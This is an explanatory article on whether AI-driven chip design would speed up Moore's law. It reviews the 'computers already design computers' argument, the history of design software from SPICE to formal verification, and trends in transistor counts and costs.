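# Computer-aided chip design and the pace of Moore's law

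## What is the argument about computers designing computers?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern chip, a piece of silicon often no bigger than a fingernail, can carry many billions of them. Since the 1970s engineers have used computers to help design chips, so each generation of chips has helped to produce the next. Some writers on the future of AI point out that computing power grew at a roughly steady exponential rate throughout this period, and conclude that an AI system that designs chips would continue an old trend rather than start a new one. Their critics answer that software that takes over the designer's job differs from software that the designer uses.

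### Moore's law and its variants

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from the previous six years. On a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a straight line, which means the number was growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Moore extended the line by a decade and correctly forecast that the number would double every year, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975, with more data, he lengthened the doubling period to two years.

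Moore predicted a doubling in the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, not in the number on the densest chip anyone could build. His phrase for this, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moores law*, was "complexity for minimum component costs". Another encyclopedia article, *Moore's Law*, explains the trade-off. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one but raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. The cost per component is lowest where these two effects balance.

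People also use the name "Moore's law" for trends in speed and price. David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, put the doubling time for speed at 18 months, reasoning that transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous. For a long time the difference mattered little, but speed and transistor counts later stopped rising together. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from about 5 million in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, and levelled off soon afterwards because faster chips would have overheated. Transistor counts kept climbing, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Computing power per dollar follows its own curve, so anyone who claims that "the exponential" held or broke has to say which quantity they mean.

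### Designing a chip and making one

Making a better chip involves both process technology and design. Process technology is the manufacturing methods that determine how small and cheap transistors can be. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, a factory has to shrink each one to about 0.7 times its previous length and width, since 0.7 times 0.7 is roughly a half. Design determines what the transistors do and where they go. Different companies often do the two jobs. For example, Nvidia designs its processors and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

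Engineers first write a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. They then describe the chip's behaviour in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which looks like an ordinary computer program. Logic synthesis software translates the RTL code into a network of logic gates, small groups of transistors that compute elementary functions such as AND and OR. In macro placement and routing, engineers and their layout software place the large blocks, such as memories, fit the small gates around them, and draw the wires that connect everything. Verification, which in practice runs alongside the other steps, checks by simulation or proof that the design meets its specification. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. In fabrication, the factory builds up the transistors and wires on silicon, layer by layer. Electronic design automation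 (EDA) is the software for all the steps before fabrication.

The split between design and process technology matters a good deal for what follows. Moore's law counts transistors, and process technology largely sets how many of them fit on a chip at a bearable cost. Better design software can make a chip faster, thriftier or quicker to finish, and it lets engineers find a use for another billion transistors. It does not make a transistor smaller. A great advance in design could therefore leave the transistor count on its old line while it changed the speed or the price of computing considerably. (Factories use computers too, to simulate and run their manufacturing processes, so computing power also reaches process technology by a route that has nothing to do with chip design.)

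### The argument and the people who made it

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computers have been a growing input to chip design since the 1970s.
2. Over the same decades the exponential growth of computing power did not bend; that is, its slope on a logarithmic chart did not change for good.
3. AI-driven chip design is more of the same input.
4. So nobody should expect AI-driven chip design to bend the curve.

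Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims that anyone can check against the record. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines two claims. AI would have to provide the same kind of help as the older software, and a similar amount of it. Even if the kind of help were the same, there could be so much more of it that the past would be a poor guide.

The argument began as a reply to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The version for chips supposes that the designers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Their first doubling of speed takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

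Damien Sullivan (1998) disputed this story's starting point in *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson had quoted a passage that described the steady doubling of computer performance as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan thought those minds were already greatly enhanced by programs that help to lay out a chip and simulate it before anyone builds it. An engineer builds chip C0, uses it to design the faster C1, and uses C1 to design C2. He doubted that engineers could have produced the chips of 1998 without using earlier chips, at least not within two years, and perhaps not at all if the details of Intel's Pentium Pro were more than a person could keep track of on paper.

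Sullivan added what he called a crude model of thinking, in which the unaided brain comes up with scenarios, evaluates them and remembers the results. People moved much of the remembering to paper and then much of the evaluating to computers, which left the engineer free to come up with ideas. He thought the next step was obvious, presumably that machines would supply the ideas as well, but he saw no reason why that step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". In exponential growth the doubling time stays fixed, while in explosive growth it shrinks. Sullivan offered a challenge more than a proof. The first two steps had not caused an explosion, and he wanted to know what would make the third one different. He also wanted to compare the thought that an Intel engineer can really commit to chip design with the power of the chips on that engineer's desk, but he admitted that he did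 not know how.

A broader version of the argument came out of Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate in late 2008 over whether AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) cast the commenter Tim Tyler as what he called a straw man, who holds that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied in the comments that he had not said quite that, but that he would gladly defend a similar claim, that Moore's law is one sign of a process in which each generation's developments speed up the progress that leads to the next. He granted that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel. He thought their main effect was indirect, through the people elsewhere who use the chips to write design software, build monitors and keyboards, and publish the knowledge that Intel's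 engineers look up.

Tyler's undated essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* gives the reason for expecting no jump. He wrote that no one could design a modern processor without computers, and that machines take over the remaining human work gradually, so they will already be doing most of the work when the last slow human stops being involved. In programming, for example, he expected people to keep reviewing the machines' code, but less and less often as their confidence grew. This is a much weaker claim than step 4, because it rules out a sudden break but not a gradual speedup, which Tyler's reply to Yudkowsky comes close to predicting.

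The novelist Ramez Naam gave the argument its best-known example, which is Intel. In his 2010 version, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design its next processors. The faster processors make the design computers more powerful, which allows more elaborate simulations and lets the design software take on more of the load from the hundreds of people who work on each chip. Naam called this "a direct feedback loop" between Intel's output and its capabilities, and observed that it had not led to a runaway. His 2014 essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" again used Intel as an example of an intelligence greater than any human's.

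Naam's evidence is weaker than his example. To show that self-improving organisations do not run away, he pointed out that Google's growth in revenue, staff and servers had slowed in percentage terms, and that the same was true of Intel. These figures measure a company's size, and a company can stop growing while its chips keep improving at the pace of Moore's law. A reader of the blog post *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) made the related objection that the joint intelligence of Intel's people and processors was growing exponentially, so the example seemed to count against Naam. This objection works only if exponential growth counts as a runaway, and neither Naam nor Sullivan thought it did.

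Naam gave a better reason to expect modest gains in a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky (Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*). He noted that for many interesting problems, exponentially more computing power produces roughly linear progress. Finding the best possible arrangement of blocks on a chip is one such problem, although designers need only a good arrangement. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, notes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess and calls it very plausible that the same is true of machine design.

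Even if the argument succeeds, step 4 concerns only whether the pace of doubling changes, and steady doubling could still make the world very strange. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed with Naam that no AI would race ahead within days or weeks. He assumed only that computing power would keep doubling every 18 months. At that rate, an AI that needs 10,000 computers when it first appears would need about 100 ten years later, and one ten years after that.

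### The same fact, the opposite conclusion

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil started from premise 1 but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas today's computers work out many details of the next generation's design. He concluded that the rate of growth itself rises, because better tools speed up the search for still better ones and because people put more money and effort into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

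Kurzweil could say this because he rejected premise 2. By his figures, computing power per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950, and about one year when he wrote. His curve tracks price rather than transistors, and it begins decades before chips existed. So Kurzweil and Sullivan may each be right about the quantity they had in mind.

### Is the feedback strong or weak?

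"Computers already help to design computers, and nothing happened" can mean that design feedback, the effect by which better computers make the next ones easier to develop, is too weak to matter. It can also mean that the feedback is strong and is part of the reason growth is exponential.

In the comments under his post, Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell these apart by imagining that Intel suddenly had far more or far less computing power. If its progress sped up or slowed down enormously, the output of Moore's law would be keeping the research behind Moore's law on track, and the loop could plausibly explain the exponential. If progress changed by only a small fraction, as he guessed it would, the exponential would need another explanation. He suggested that buyers might respond only to multiples of computing power, so that Intel spends only what it takes to reach a certain multiple in each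 generation.

Strong feedback need not make the curve bend upwards. Hanson made the general point in the same thread that some loops of mutually reinforcing factors produce no acceleration. In a hypothetical case, each new chip takes twice as much design work as the last, and each new generation of computers lets an engineer do twice as much work. A team that finishes one chip in two years then keeps finishing one every two years, and the curve stays a straight line. If the team's computers stopped improving, the next chip would take four years and the one after it eight.

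The implication for AI depends on how much it raises engineers' productivity compared with how much the design work grows. Suppose that in one generation AI made each engineer ten times as productive, while the work only doubled as usual. The design would take about five months. Whether finished chips came faster would depend on the factory. On the strong reading, the past straight-line trend reflects a balance between better tools and harder problems, and step 4 follows only if AI doesn't change that balance.

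If the feedback is weak, a different conclusion follows, and it depends on which link is weak. Computers may contribute little to design because design is limited by the engineers' own thinking. In that case, the past doesn't show what would happen if a machine did that thinking, so premise 2 doesn't support step 4. Or design may contribute little to the transistor count because process technology sets it. Then even a perfect automatic designer would barely affect Moore's law in the strict sense. Step 4 would be true, but for a reason unrelated to the history of design software. Vinding similarly suggests that a millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy.

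Sullivan clearly believed in strong feedback, since he doubted that anyone could build current chips without earlier ones. Tyler believed in it too, but for civilisation as a whole and not for Intel alone. People who make looser versions of the argument tend to combine the strong and weak readings, saying that computers already do a huge part of the design work (strong) and that this has made little difference (weak). Both claims can be true only if chips became harder to improve about as fast as design tools improved.

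## What parts of chip design have computers taken over since the 1970s?

In his 1965 paper, Gordon Moore worried that engineers might not be able to define and design chips as fast as factories could pack components onto them. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) begins its history of the company's design software with this worry. It was a reasonable one, since the paper's list of Intel processors shows growth from 2,300 transistors in the 4004 of 1971 to 3.1 million in the Pentium of 1993. Intel could not have hired engineers fast enough to keep up with this 1,300-fold increase, so it automated one task at a time. Whenever a task became too painful to do the old way, somebody found a new method and wrote a tool for it. At each level of the design, software typically took over the checking first and the creating much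 later.

### Circuit simulation

Before simulators were common, engineers tested a new circuit by building a breadboard, a prototype made of separate components, and measuring what it did. In April 1973 Donald Pederson of the University of California, Berkeley, presented SPICE, a program that predicts a circuit's behaviour by calculation. nanoHUB, a teaching site for nanotechnology, describes the change as "using computers to build better computers". The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SPICE developed* dates two earlier simulators, IBM's TAP and Boeing's CIRCUS, to 1962 and 1965, so computers had a part in circuit design before the 1970s.

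An engineer gives SPICE a list of components and the connections between them. The program writes one equation for each node, or junction, stating that the currents flowing in equal the currents flowing out. These equations are hard to solve directly because the current through a transistor does not rise in proportion to the voltage. The program therefore starts with a guess at the voltages, replaces each transistor's current-voltage curve with a straight line near that guess, and solves the simpler equations. It repeats this with the new voltages until they barely change, then moves on to the next small time step. The work grows with the number of nodes and time steps.

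Laurence Nagel wrote SPICE as a graduate student on a mainframe that gave him 256 kilobytes of memory by day and 384 at night. Nagel (2004) recalls in *The Life of SPICE* that the largest circuit it could handle had about 25 transistors. Thirty years later, simulators could handle circuits a thousand times larger, but by Nagel's count chips had grown by a factor of about a million over the same period, from tens of transistors to tens of millions. SPICE could therefore simulate a shrinking part of each chip, although it remained the standard tool for small circuits that need high accuracy. For everything else, engineers needed cruder, faster models. According to EEJournal, Jim Solomon of National Semiconductor wrote simplified models that ran up to 100 times faster than transistor-level SPICE, when his company's chips were getting too big to design by hand.

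### Layout checking and design rules

A chip's layout is a stack of drawings, one for each layer of material. In the early 1970s, people cut the patterns into sheets of red film and shrank them photographically to make masks, the stencils through which a factory projects light onto the silicon. Soon the drawings no longer fit on paper, so draftsmen moved them into computers. Two decades later, to show the scale of a layout, Charles Seitz showed an audience a plot of a square of chip a quarter of a millimetre wide and calculated that the whole chip would fill 6,400 such plots (Spencer and Seitz, 1997, in *Engines of Progress*).

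Layout checking compares the shapes in a chip's layout with the factory's design rules, which specify the narrowest line and smallest gap it can print reliably. Software measures every shape and its distance from its neighbours, which people used to do by eye, and badly. Each added transistor means more shapes to measure.

In their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), Carver Mead and Lynn Conway simplified chip layout rules by stating them as multiples of a single length, which they called lambda. Engineers could then design a chip without knowing much about any particular factory, and could adapt a layout to a finer process by choosing a smaller lambda. The book also influenced Intel by favouring circuits that move in step with a clock, so that every signal has settled before the next tick. This allowed different engineers to check a circuit's logic and its speed separately. Intel's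 engineers could therefore describe a whole processor as a computer program without modelling the delay of each gate. For the 8087 arithmetic chip, in 1978, they wrote such a program in FORTRAN after drawing the circuits. For the next processor, the 80286, they wrote the program first and drew the circuits from it.

### Placement by simulated annealing

Once the circuits are designed, someone has to decide where each one goes on the chip. Short wires make a chip faster, but packing connected circuits closely together can leave no room for the wires. There are far too many possible arrangements to check them all. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) discusses the same difficulty in the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Exact methods at the time could solve it for only a few hundred cities, because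 the effort required grew exponentially with the number of cities.

An obvious shortcut is to start from some arrangement and keep every change that improves it. This usually gets stuck in an arrangement that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist. To avoid this, the three researchers, who worked at IBM, designed an algorithm that imitates the slow cooling of a metal. A metal that cools slowly can settle into a nearly perfect crystal, while one that cools quickly freezes with many defects.

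1. Choose a cost function, such as total wire length plus a penalty for crowding, and start from any arrangement at a high "temperature" T. Here T is only a number, in the same units as the cost.
2. Make a small random change, for instance by swapping two circuits, and calculate the change in cost, ΔE.
3. If the cost falls or stays the same, keep the change. If it rises, keep the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T).
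4. Repeat until the average cost at this temperature stops drifting.
5. Lower T a little and go back to step 2. Stop when the arrangement no longer changes.

Suppose a swap would worsen the layout's score by 10 units. At a temperature of 10, the program accepts it 37% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, about once in 22,000 tries. At high temperatures the search can escape poor arrangements, so the chip's broad plan emerges early. As the temperature falls, the search makes only small repairs, which settle the details. More circuits mean more swaps to try at every temperature, and slower cooling generally gives a better result, so the method can use almost any amount of computing power.

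Intel used TimberWolf, a simulated annealing program from Berkeley, on its 386 processor of 1985. Gelsinger and colleagues admit that the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best", but the layouts were good, and the team had plenty of computing time on an IBM mainframe to adjust the settings. Annealing is still in use, and researchers have compared reinforcement learning with it and other older methods.

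### Logic synthesis

On the 80286, Intel's engineers translated the RTL code into gates and transistors by hand. They then typed the result into a computer and simulated it alongside the RTL, comparing the two signal by signal at every clock tick. They had to make any later change in both versions.

Logic synthesis software now does the translation that engineers once did by hand. It turns the RTL code into Boolean equations, simplifies them, and looks for expressions that several parts of the circuit can share. It then builds the equations out of gates from a library of standard designs, and swaps in larger or smaller versions of the gates until signals arrive on time. Finding the smallest possible circuit would again take exponential effort, so the programs use rules of thumb to find a good one. Bigger chips have more equations to simplify and more signal paths to time.

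A change in process technology helped synthesis succeed. Intel's earlier chips used a type of transistor circuit that engineers could improve with clever tricks, and a program restricted to standard gates could not match a good engineer. With the 386, Intel moved to CMOS, which nearly all later chips use, and the tricks lost most of their value. Software produced the 386's control logic, while people still designed the data-handling parts by hand. For the 486, which had 1.2 million transistors, the team aimed to go from RTL code to layout automatically, with no hand-drawn circuits in between. Synthesis spread to other companies through firms such as Synopsys, co-founded by Sangiovanni Vincentelli, the Berkeley professor who had worked with Intel.

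Engineers now described what a circuit should do, and a program chose the gates. Attempts to automate much more of the design were less successful. Gajski (2003) listed silicon compilation, the hope of generating a correct chip automatically from a high-level description, among the field's flops and commented that not everything can be automated.

### Formal verification and emulators

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It looked up intermediate values in a table that was missing five entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, which explains how the error survived testing. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

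Simulation checks only the cases that someone runs. A circuit that combines two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Formal verification uses software to prove statements that cover every case. Equivalence checking proves that the gates from synthesis compute the same function as the RTL code. Property checking proves that the chip can never reach a forbidden state, such as two units sending data down the same wires at once. Researchers had developed these methods before 1994, but the Pentium error gave Intel a strong reason to apply them to arithmetic. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of states a circuit might be in, so the software still runs out of time or memory on large designs, even though it handles many states together.

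This limit kept formal methods from replacing simulation. Foster's *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?* presents a 2008 survey chart in which 19% of projects used formal property checking.

Emulators run an unfinished chip design much faster than software simulation can. An emulator is a cabinet full of reprogrammable chips, or of purpose-built processors, that engineers configure to behave like the design. For a large chip meant to run at two billion clock ticks a second, a software simulation that manages 100 ticks a second would need about 230 days to cover one second of operation, while an emulator running at a million ticks a second would need 33 minutes. That is fast enough for engineers to start an operating system on the design before the chip is made. An emulator must hold the whole design, so larger chips need larger emulators. Manufacturers build these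 from the previous generation of chips, which makes emulators one of the most literal examples of Sullivan's picture of chip C0 helping to produce C1.

### Simulating transistors and correcting masks

The tools described so far help people use transistors, but two others help make them and so bear on Moore's law in the strict sense.

Process engineers used to find out how a new transistor behaved by making batches of trial wafers, which takes weeks. Simulation software divides the transistor into a fine mesh and solves the equations for voltage and current at each point. Related programs simulate manufacturing steps, such as implanting impurities. The calculation has become harder as transistors have shrunk, because a few atoms out of place can change a small transistor's behaviour, so engineers have to simulate many slightly different copies. ITRS's *Design* (2011), the design chapter of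 the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, says the advantage of simulation is that it can explore a wide range of such variations largely automatically and at small cost.

In computational lithography, software corrects the mask to compensate for blurring when the chip is printed. In 1995 factories were preparing to print features 250 nanometres wide with light of almost exactly that wavelength, and later features were much smaller than the wavelength. Light spreads as it passes through such small openings, so a square on the mask prints as a blob. The software calculates the blurred image, compares it with the shape the designer wanted, shifts the edges of the mask pattern, and repeats the process. The corrected mask may look little like the circuit it prints. Correction becomes harder as features shrink, because there are more of them, each one disturbs more of its neighbours, and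 the tolerances are tighter.

For years chipmakers ran these corrections on large groups of ordinary processors. In March 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, software that runs them on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia said this was up to 40 times faster and that 500 of its GPU systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. A year later it announced that TSMC was putting the software into production. TSMC also manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, so these chips now directly help make the masks for later GPUs.

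### How much more can one engineer design?

In the mid-1990s the industry doubted that this automation would be enough. William Spencer, who then headed the research consortium SEMATECH, showed a chart in which chip complexity grew by about 60% a year while designers' productivity grew by about 20%. At those rates, a chip would take 18 times as much labour to design after ten years. Spencer and Seitz called this the design productivity crisis, and the roadmap later called it the design productivity gap.

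The crisis did not arrive in that form. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, reviewed a similar SEMATECH warning from 1997 and concluded that the industry never felt the effects. One reason is that productivity grew faster than 20% a year. The research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated for the roadmap that a designer could complete 4,000 logic gates in 1990, and the roadmap's figure for 2011 was 1.2 million. That is a 300-fold rise, or 31% a year. ITRS divides this rise among the following changes.

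| Year | Change | Gates per designer per year | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point: RTL design | 4,000 | – |
| 1993 | Design teams run placement and routing software themselves | 5,550 | 1.4 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 9,090 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 4.4 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 1.4 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 91,000 | 1.6 |
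| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 | 1.4 |
| 2005 | Modelling above RTL | 200,000 | 1.6 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | 3.0 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 | 2.0 |

Most of the rise comes from reusing designs. The three kinds of reuse and the repeated processors together account for a factor of about 37, while the new software and modelling methods account for only about 5. Reuse also depends on software, since nobody could join hundreds of ready-made blocks and check the result without it. But the factor of 300 includes a great deal of human work that went into the reused designs, so it is not the contribution of computers alone.

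Even the factor of 5 may be too high. The table includes a 60% gain from modelling above RTL, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Does System Design Still Need Abstraction?* reported that the expected move to designing at that level had not happened after about 15 years. The estimates are also rough. A Japanese working group put 1999 productivity on newly designed logic at 360,000 gates a year, more than six times Gartner's figure.

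In *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, Kahng, Lee and Li ran the same three small designs through several versions of a leading placement and routing tool released between 2010 and 2015. On average, circuits produced by the oldest version used 13% more wire and drew 9% more power than those produced by the newest. These gains are useful but very small compared with the growth in transistor counts over those years.

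Productivity growth of 31% a year also falls short of Moore's law, since doubling every two years requires 41% a year. Over 21 years the difference compounds to a factor of nearly five. Companies made up part of it by hiring. Collett (2010), in *The rise and fall of productivity*, had measured design projects for more than ten years, and he took the steady growth of design teams as proof that productivity was rising more slowly than complexity. Another part of the shortfall showed up in the chips. Kahng and colleagues report that from 2007 each new generation of process technology allowed transistor density to double, but leading products achieved only 1.6 times. These effects were milder than forecasters in the 1990s had feared.

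### What would a chip cost without the tools?

The roadmap used the productivity estimates to calculate the cost of designing a chip. Its model divides the number of gates on the chip by the number that one designer completes in a year, then multiplies the result by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser cost $15.1 million to design, and would have cost $342.4 million without the innovations since 1993. The 2011 edition estimated that the hardware design of a 48.9-million-gate chip for a portable consumer device cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations.

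The larger figure comes from changing only the number of gates per designer. At 1.2 million gates, the 2011 chip takes about 41 designer-years, at roughly $630,000 each. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates, it takes about 12,200 designer-years. The ratio between the two costs is 300 because the model assumes that productivity rose 300-fold, so the ratio is not independent evidence of what the tools were worth.

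The model's $7.7 billion is the cost of designing a 2011 chip with the tools of 1990, not by hand. Engineers in 1990 already had SPICE, layout checking, annealing and logic synthesis. The figure is much smaller with a later baseline. Kahng and colleagues cite the 2013 version of the model, in which a similar chip costs $45.4 million to design, but would have cost $1 billion if innovation had stopped after 2000.

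The $7.7 billion figure far overstates what the tools saved, because no company would have paid that much. A firm stuck with the methods of 1990 would have designed a smaller chip, filled more of the area with memory, which takes less design work because its pattern repeats, or bought a standard processor and done the rest in software. The benefit of the tools is the difference in value between the chip people built and the one they would have settled for, which the model doesn't estimate. ITRS partly acknowledges this, adding that without further innovation, designs would need to have "less valuable content".

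This matters less for premise 1 than it seems. A figure of 12,200 designer-years for one consumer product fits well enough with Sullivan's doubt that engineers could do without earlier chips. But the model is a poor guide to how strongly chip progress would respond to slightly more or less computing power, because it compares the tools of two different decades without varying the computers that run them.

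### Verification and the first chip from the factory

Verification has gained the least from automation relative to its needs. Reusing a finished block saves most of the work of designing it, but engineers must still check how it behaves with the rest of the chip. In 2001 microprocessor teams already had twice as many verification engineers as designers, according to ITRS. Foster, now chief verification scientist at the software maker Siemens EDA, argued in 2013 that the remedies for the design gap would not close the verification gap, which was growing much faster.

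Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group survey the industry every two years. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first version of a chip to come back from the factory is good enough to go into production. If it isn't, the team has to correct the design and pay for new masks and another manufacturing run.

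Foster told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the first-time silicon success rate had long been about 30% and had slipped to 24% before the 2024 survey. The drop from 24% to 14% is hard to interpret because the survey changed how it found participants. It drew on industry mailing lists until 2022 and has used an outside sample provider since 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). The drop from 14.4% to 5% isn't affected by this change, but it is based on 320 people in the custom-chip group, many of them working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

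Foster warns against blaming a single cause. Companies that used to buy chips, such as carmakers and cloud providers, now design their own, and Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the 2024 decline was especially steep among them. Chips also depend more on the software that runs on them, and many failures arise from interactions between parts that each passed their own tests. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that for most of the survey's history, the stable success rate suggested that verification was keeping up with complexity. If the new figures hold, the tools have started to fall behind in verification, the part of chip design that uses the most labour.

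### Did design time stay constant?

Intel's processors are the clearest evidence from the earlier decades. The seven that Gelsinger and colleagues list, from the 4004 to the Pentium, came out three or four years apart, and the gaps did not lengthen as the transistor count rose 1,300-fold. This was partly Intel's policy. Albert Yu, the head of its microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years, and he paid for research at Berkeley because he thought that only new tools could keep up that pace. The design team also grew, but not in proportion to the number of transistors. About 100 people designed the 486, which had more than 500 times as many transistors as the 4004.

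The evidence for later years is patchier. A system on a chip puts most of a device's electronics on one piece of silicon, and in 2001 ITRS gave the time for a new design of one as 12 months and projected 9 months for 2016. These are planning figures, and some real projects took much longer. *21st century digital design tools* (2013) reported months of delay between the final RTL code and tape-out on chips with a billion gates. In 2016 Kahng and colleagues put the design time of a complex chip that mixes digital and analogue circuits at 130 weeks. A programme of the US defence research agency DARPA aimed to cut this to 30 weeks.

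Design time has been only roughly constant, varying between about one and three years depending on the chip, while the number of transistors has grown many thousandfold. Better tools could in principle have let teams finish the same chip in a fraction of the time. Companies mostly used them to design much larger chips in about the same time, because a new generation of process technology made room for more transistors roughly every two years, and a competitor would use the extra space if they did not.

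## Did computing power grow faster as computers took over chip design?

If the doubling time in Moore's law dropped from two years to one and stayed there, the line on a logarithmic chart would become twice as steep. A one-off improvement, such as a sudden doubling of the number of transistors on every chip, would make the line jump once and then continue at its old slope. Real figures fluctuate, so it can take about a decade to tell a lasting change in slope from a one-off jump or a lucky run of products.

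Premise 2 of the argument is that chips kept improving at the same rate while software took over more and more of the designer's work. This is roughly true of transistor counts since the 1970s, but false of prices and speeds, which improved faster in the 1990s and much more slowly after about 2004.

### Transistors per chip

The first change in the growth rate of transistor counts was a slowdown, and it came just as computers were entering chip design. Pederson presented SPICE in 1973, and in 1975 Moore lengthened his doubling time from one year to two. Ilkka Tuomi reviewed Moore's reasons in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Since 1959 chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer features let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for 640 components, but Moore's calculation called for 64,000. Moore credited the remaining factor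 of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as layouts that wasted less space, and he expected such improvements to run out.

Tuomi thinks the calculation was wrong. Moore's example, a memory chip, stored only 16,384 bits and had about 32,000 components according to his chart. On this reading, the forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 failed. Even at 32,000, cleverness contributed a factor of 50, more than finer features or larger chips did. Better design could raise the transistor count directly in those years because chips still had wasted space to recover.

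Between Intel's 4004 of 1971 and its Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million transistors, the transistor count doubled every two years on average, as Moore had predicted, but the growth was uneven. Tuomi fitted separate trends to successive groups of Intel processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months from the 386 onwards, and 54 months for the early Pentium families. He plotted every model in Intel's list, including later versions of older designs, which may make the growth look slower than it was. The count then jumped in 1998, when Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million. The increase came from putting a block of fast memory on the same piece of silicon and needed no new process technology.

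The two-year average has held up well since then. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, which again works out at one doubling every two years since the Pentium 4, although the H100 is a much larger piece of silicon than the Pentium 4. Nvidia's later processors reach higher counts by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion transistors, and Rubin, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. Moore's law held into 2026 if the whole package counts as one chip, but it slowed if each piece of silicon is counted separately.

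### The price of a transistor

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost of manufacturing a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor

For decades the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. Each new generation of process technology roughly halved the area per transistor, so the cost of a transistor depended mainly on how often a new generation arrived. A new generation every three years lowers the cost by 21% a year, and one every two years lowers it by 29%.

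In the mid-1990s the interval between chip generations shortened from three years to two and stayed there until 2014, which was a clear acceleration. Flamm attributes it to better coordination. SEMATECH had sponsored the industry's road map to help American chipmakers compete, and equipment and materials suppliers used the road map to have their parts of the next generation ready at the same time. Intel also had its own reason to speed up, because by 1991 it was three years behind the makers of memory chips. It introduced a new generation every two years until it caught up in 1997.

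Flamm calls the whole process self-reinforcing, because cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next generation of chips. But computers had been getting cheaper for decades before 1995, so this loop alone does not explain why the pace changed when it did.

The two-year rhythm ended with Intel's 14-nanometre generation in 2014. Intel did not ship the next one in volume until late 2019. TSMC, which has since taken the lead, began volume production of its "3-nanometre" generation at the end of 2022 and of its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025, so the interval is back to about three years.

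Chipmakers disagree about whether transistors kept getting cheaper. Around 2012, companies that design chips and pay others to make them, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, began complaining that the cost of a transistor was no longer falling much. Nvidia and its competitor AMD skipped a generation of manufacturing process and used the same one for their graphics chips for five years. A Samsung marketing director said that the cost per transistor had gone up. Intel insisted that its own cost per transistor was still falling as fast as ever.

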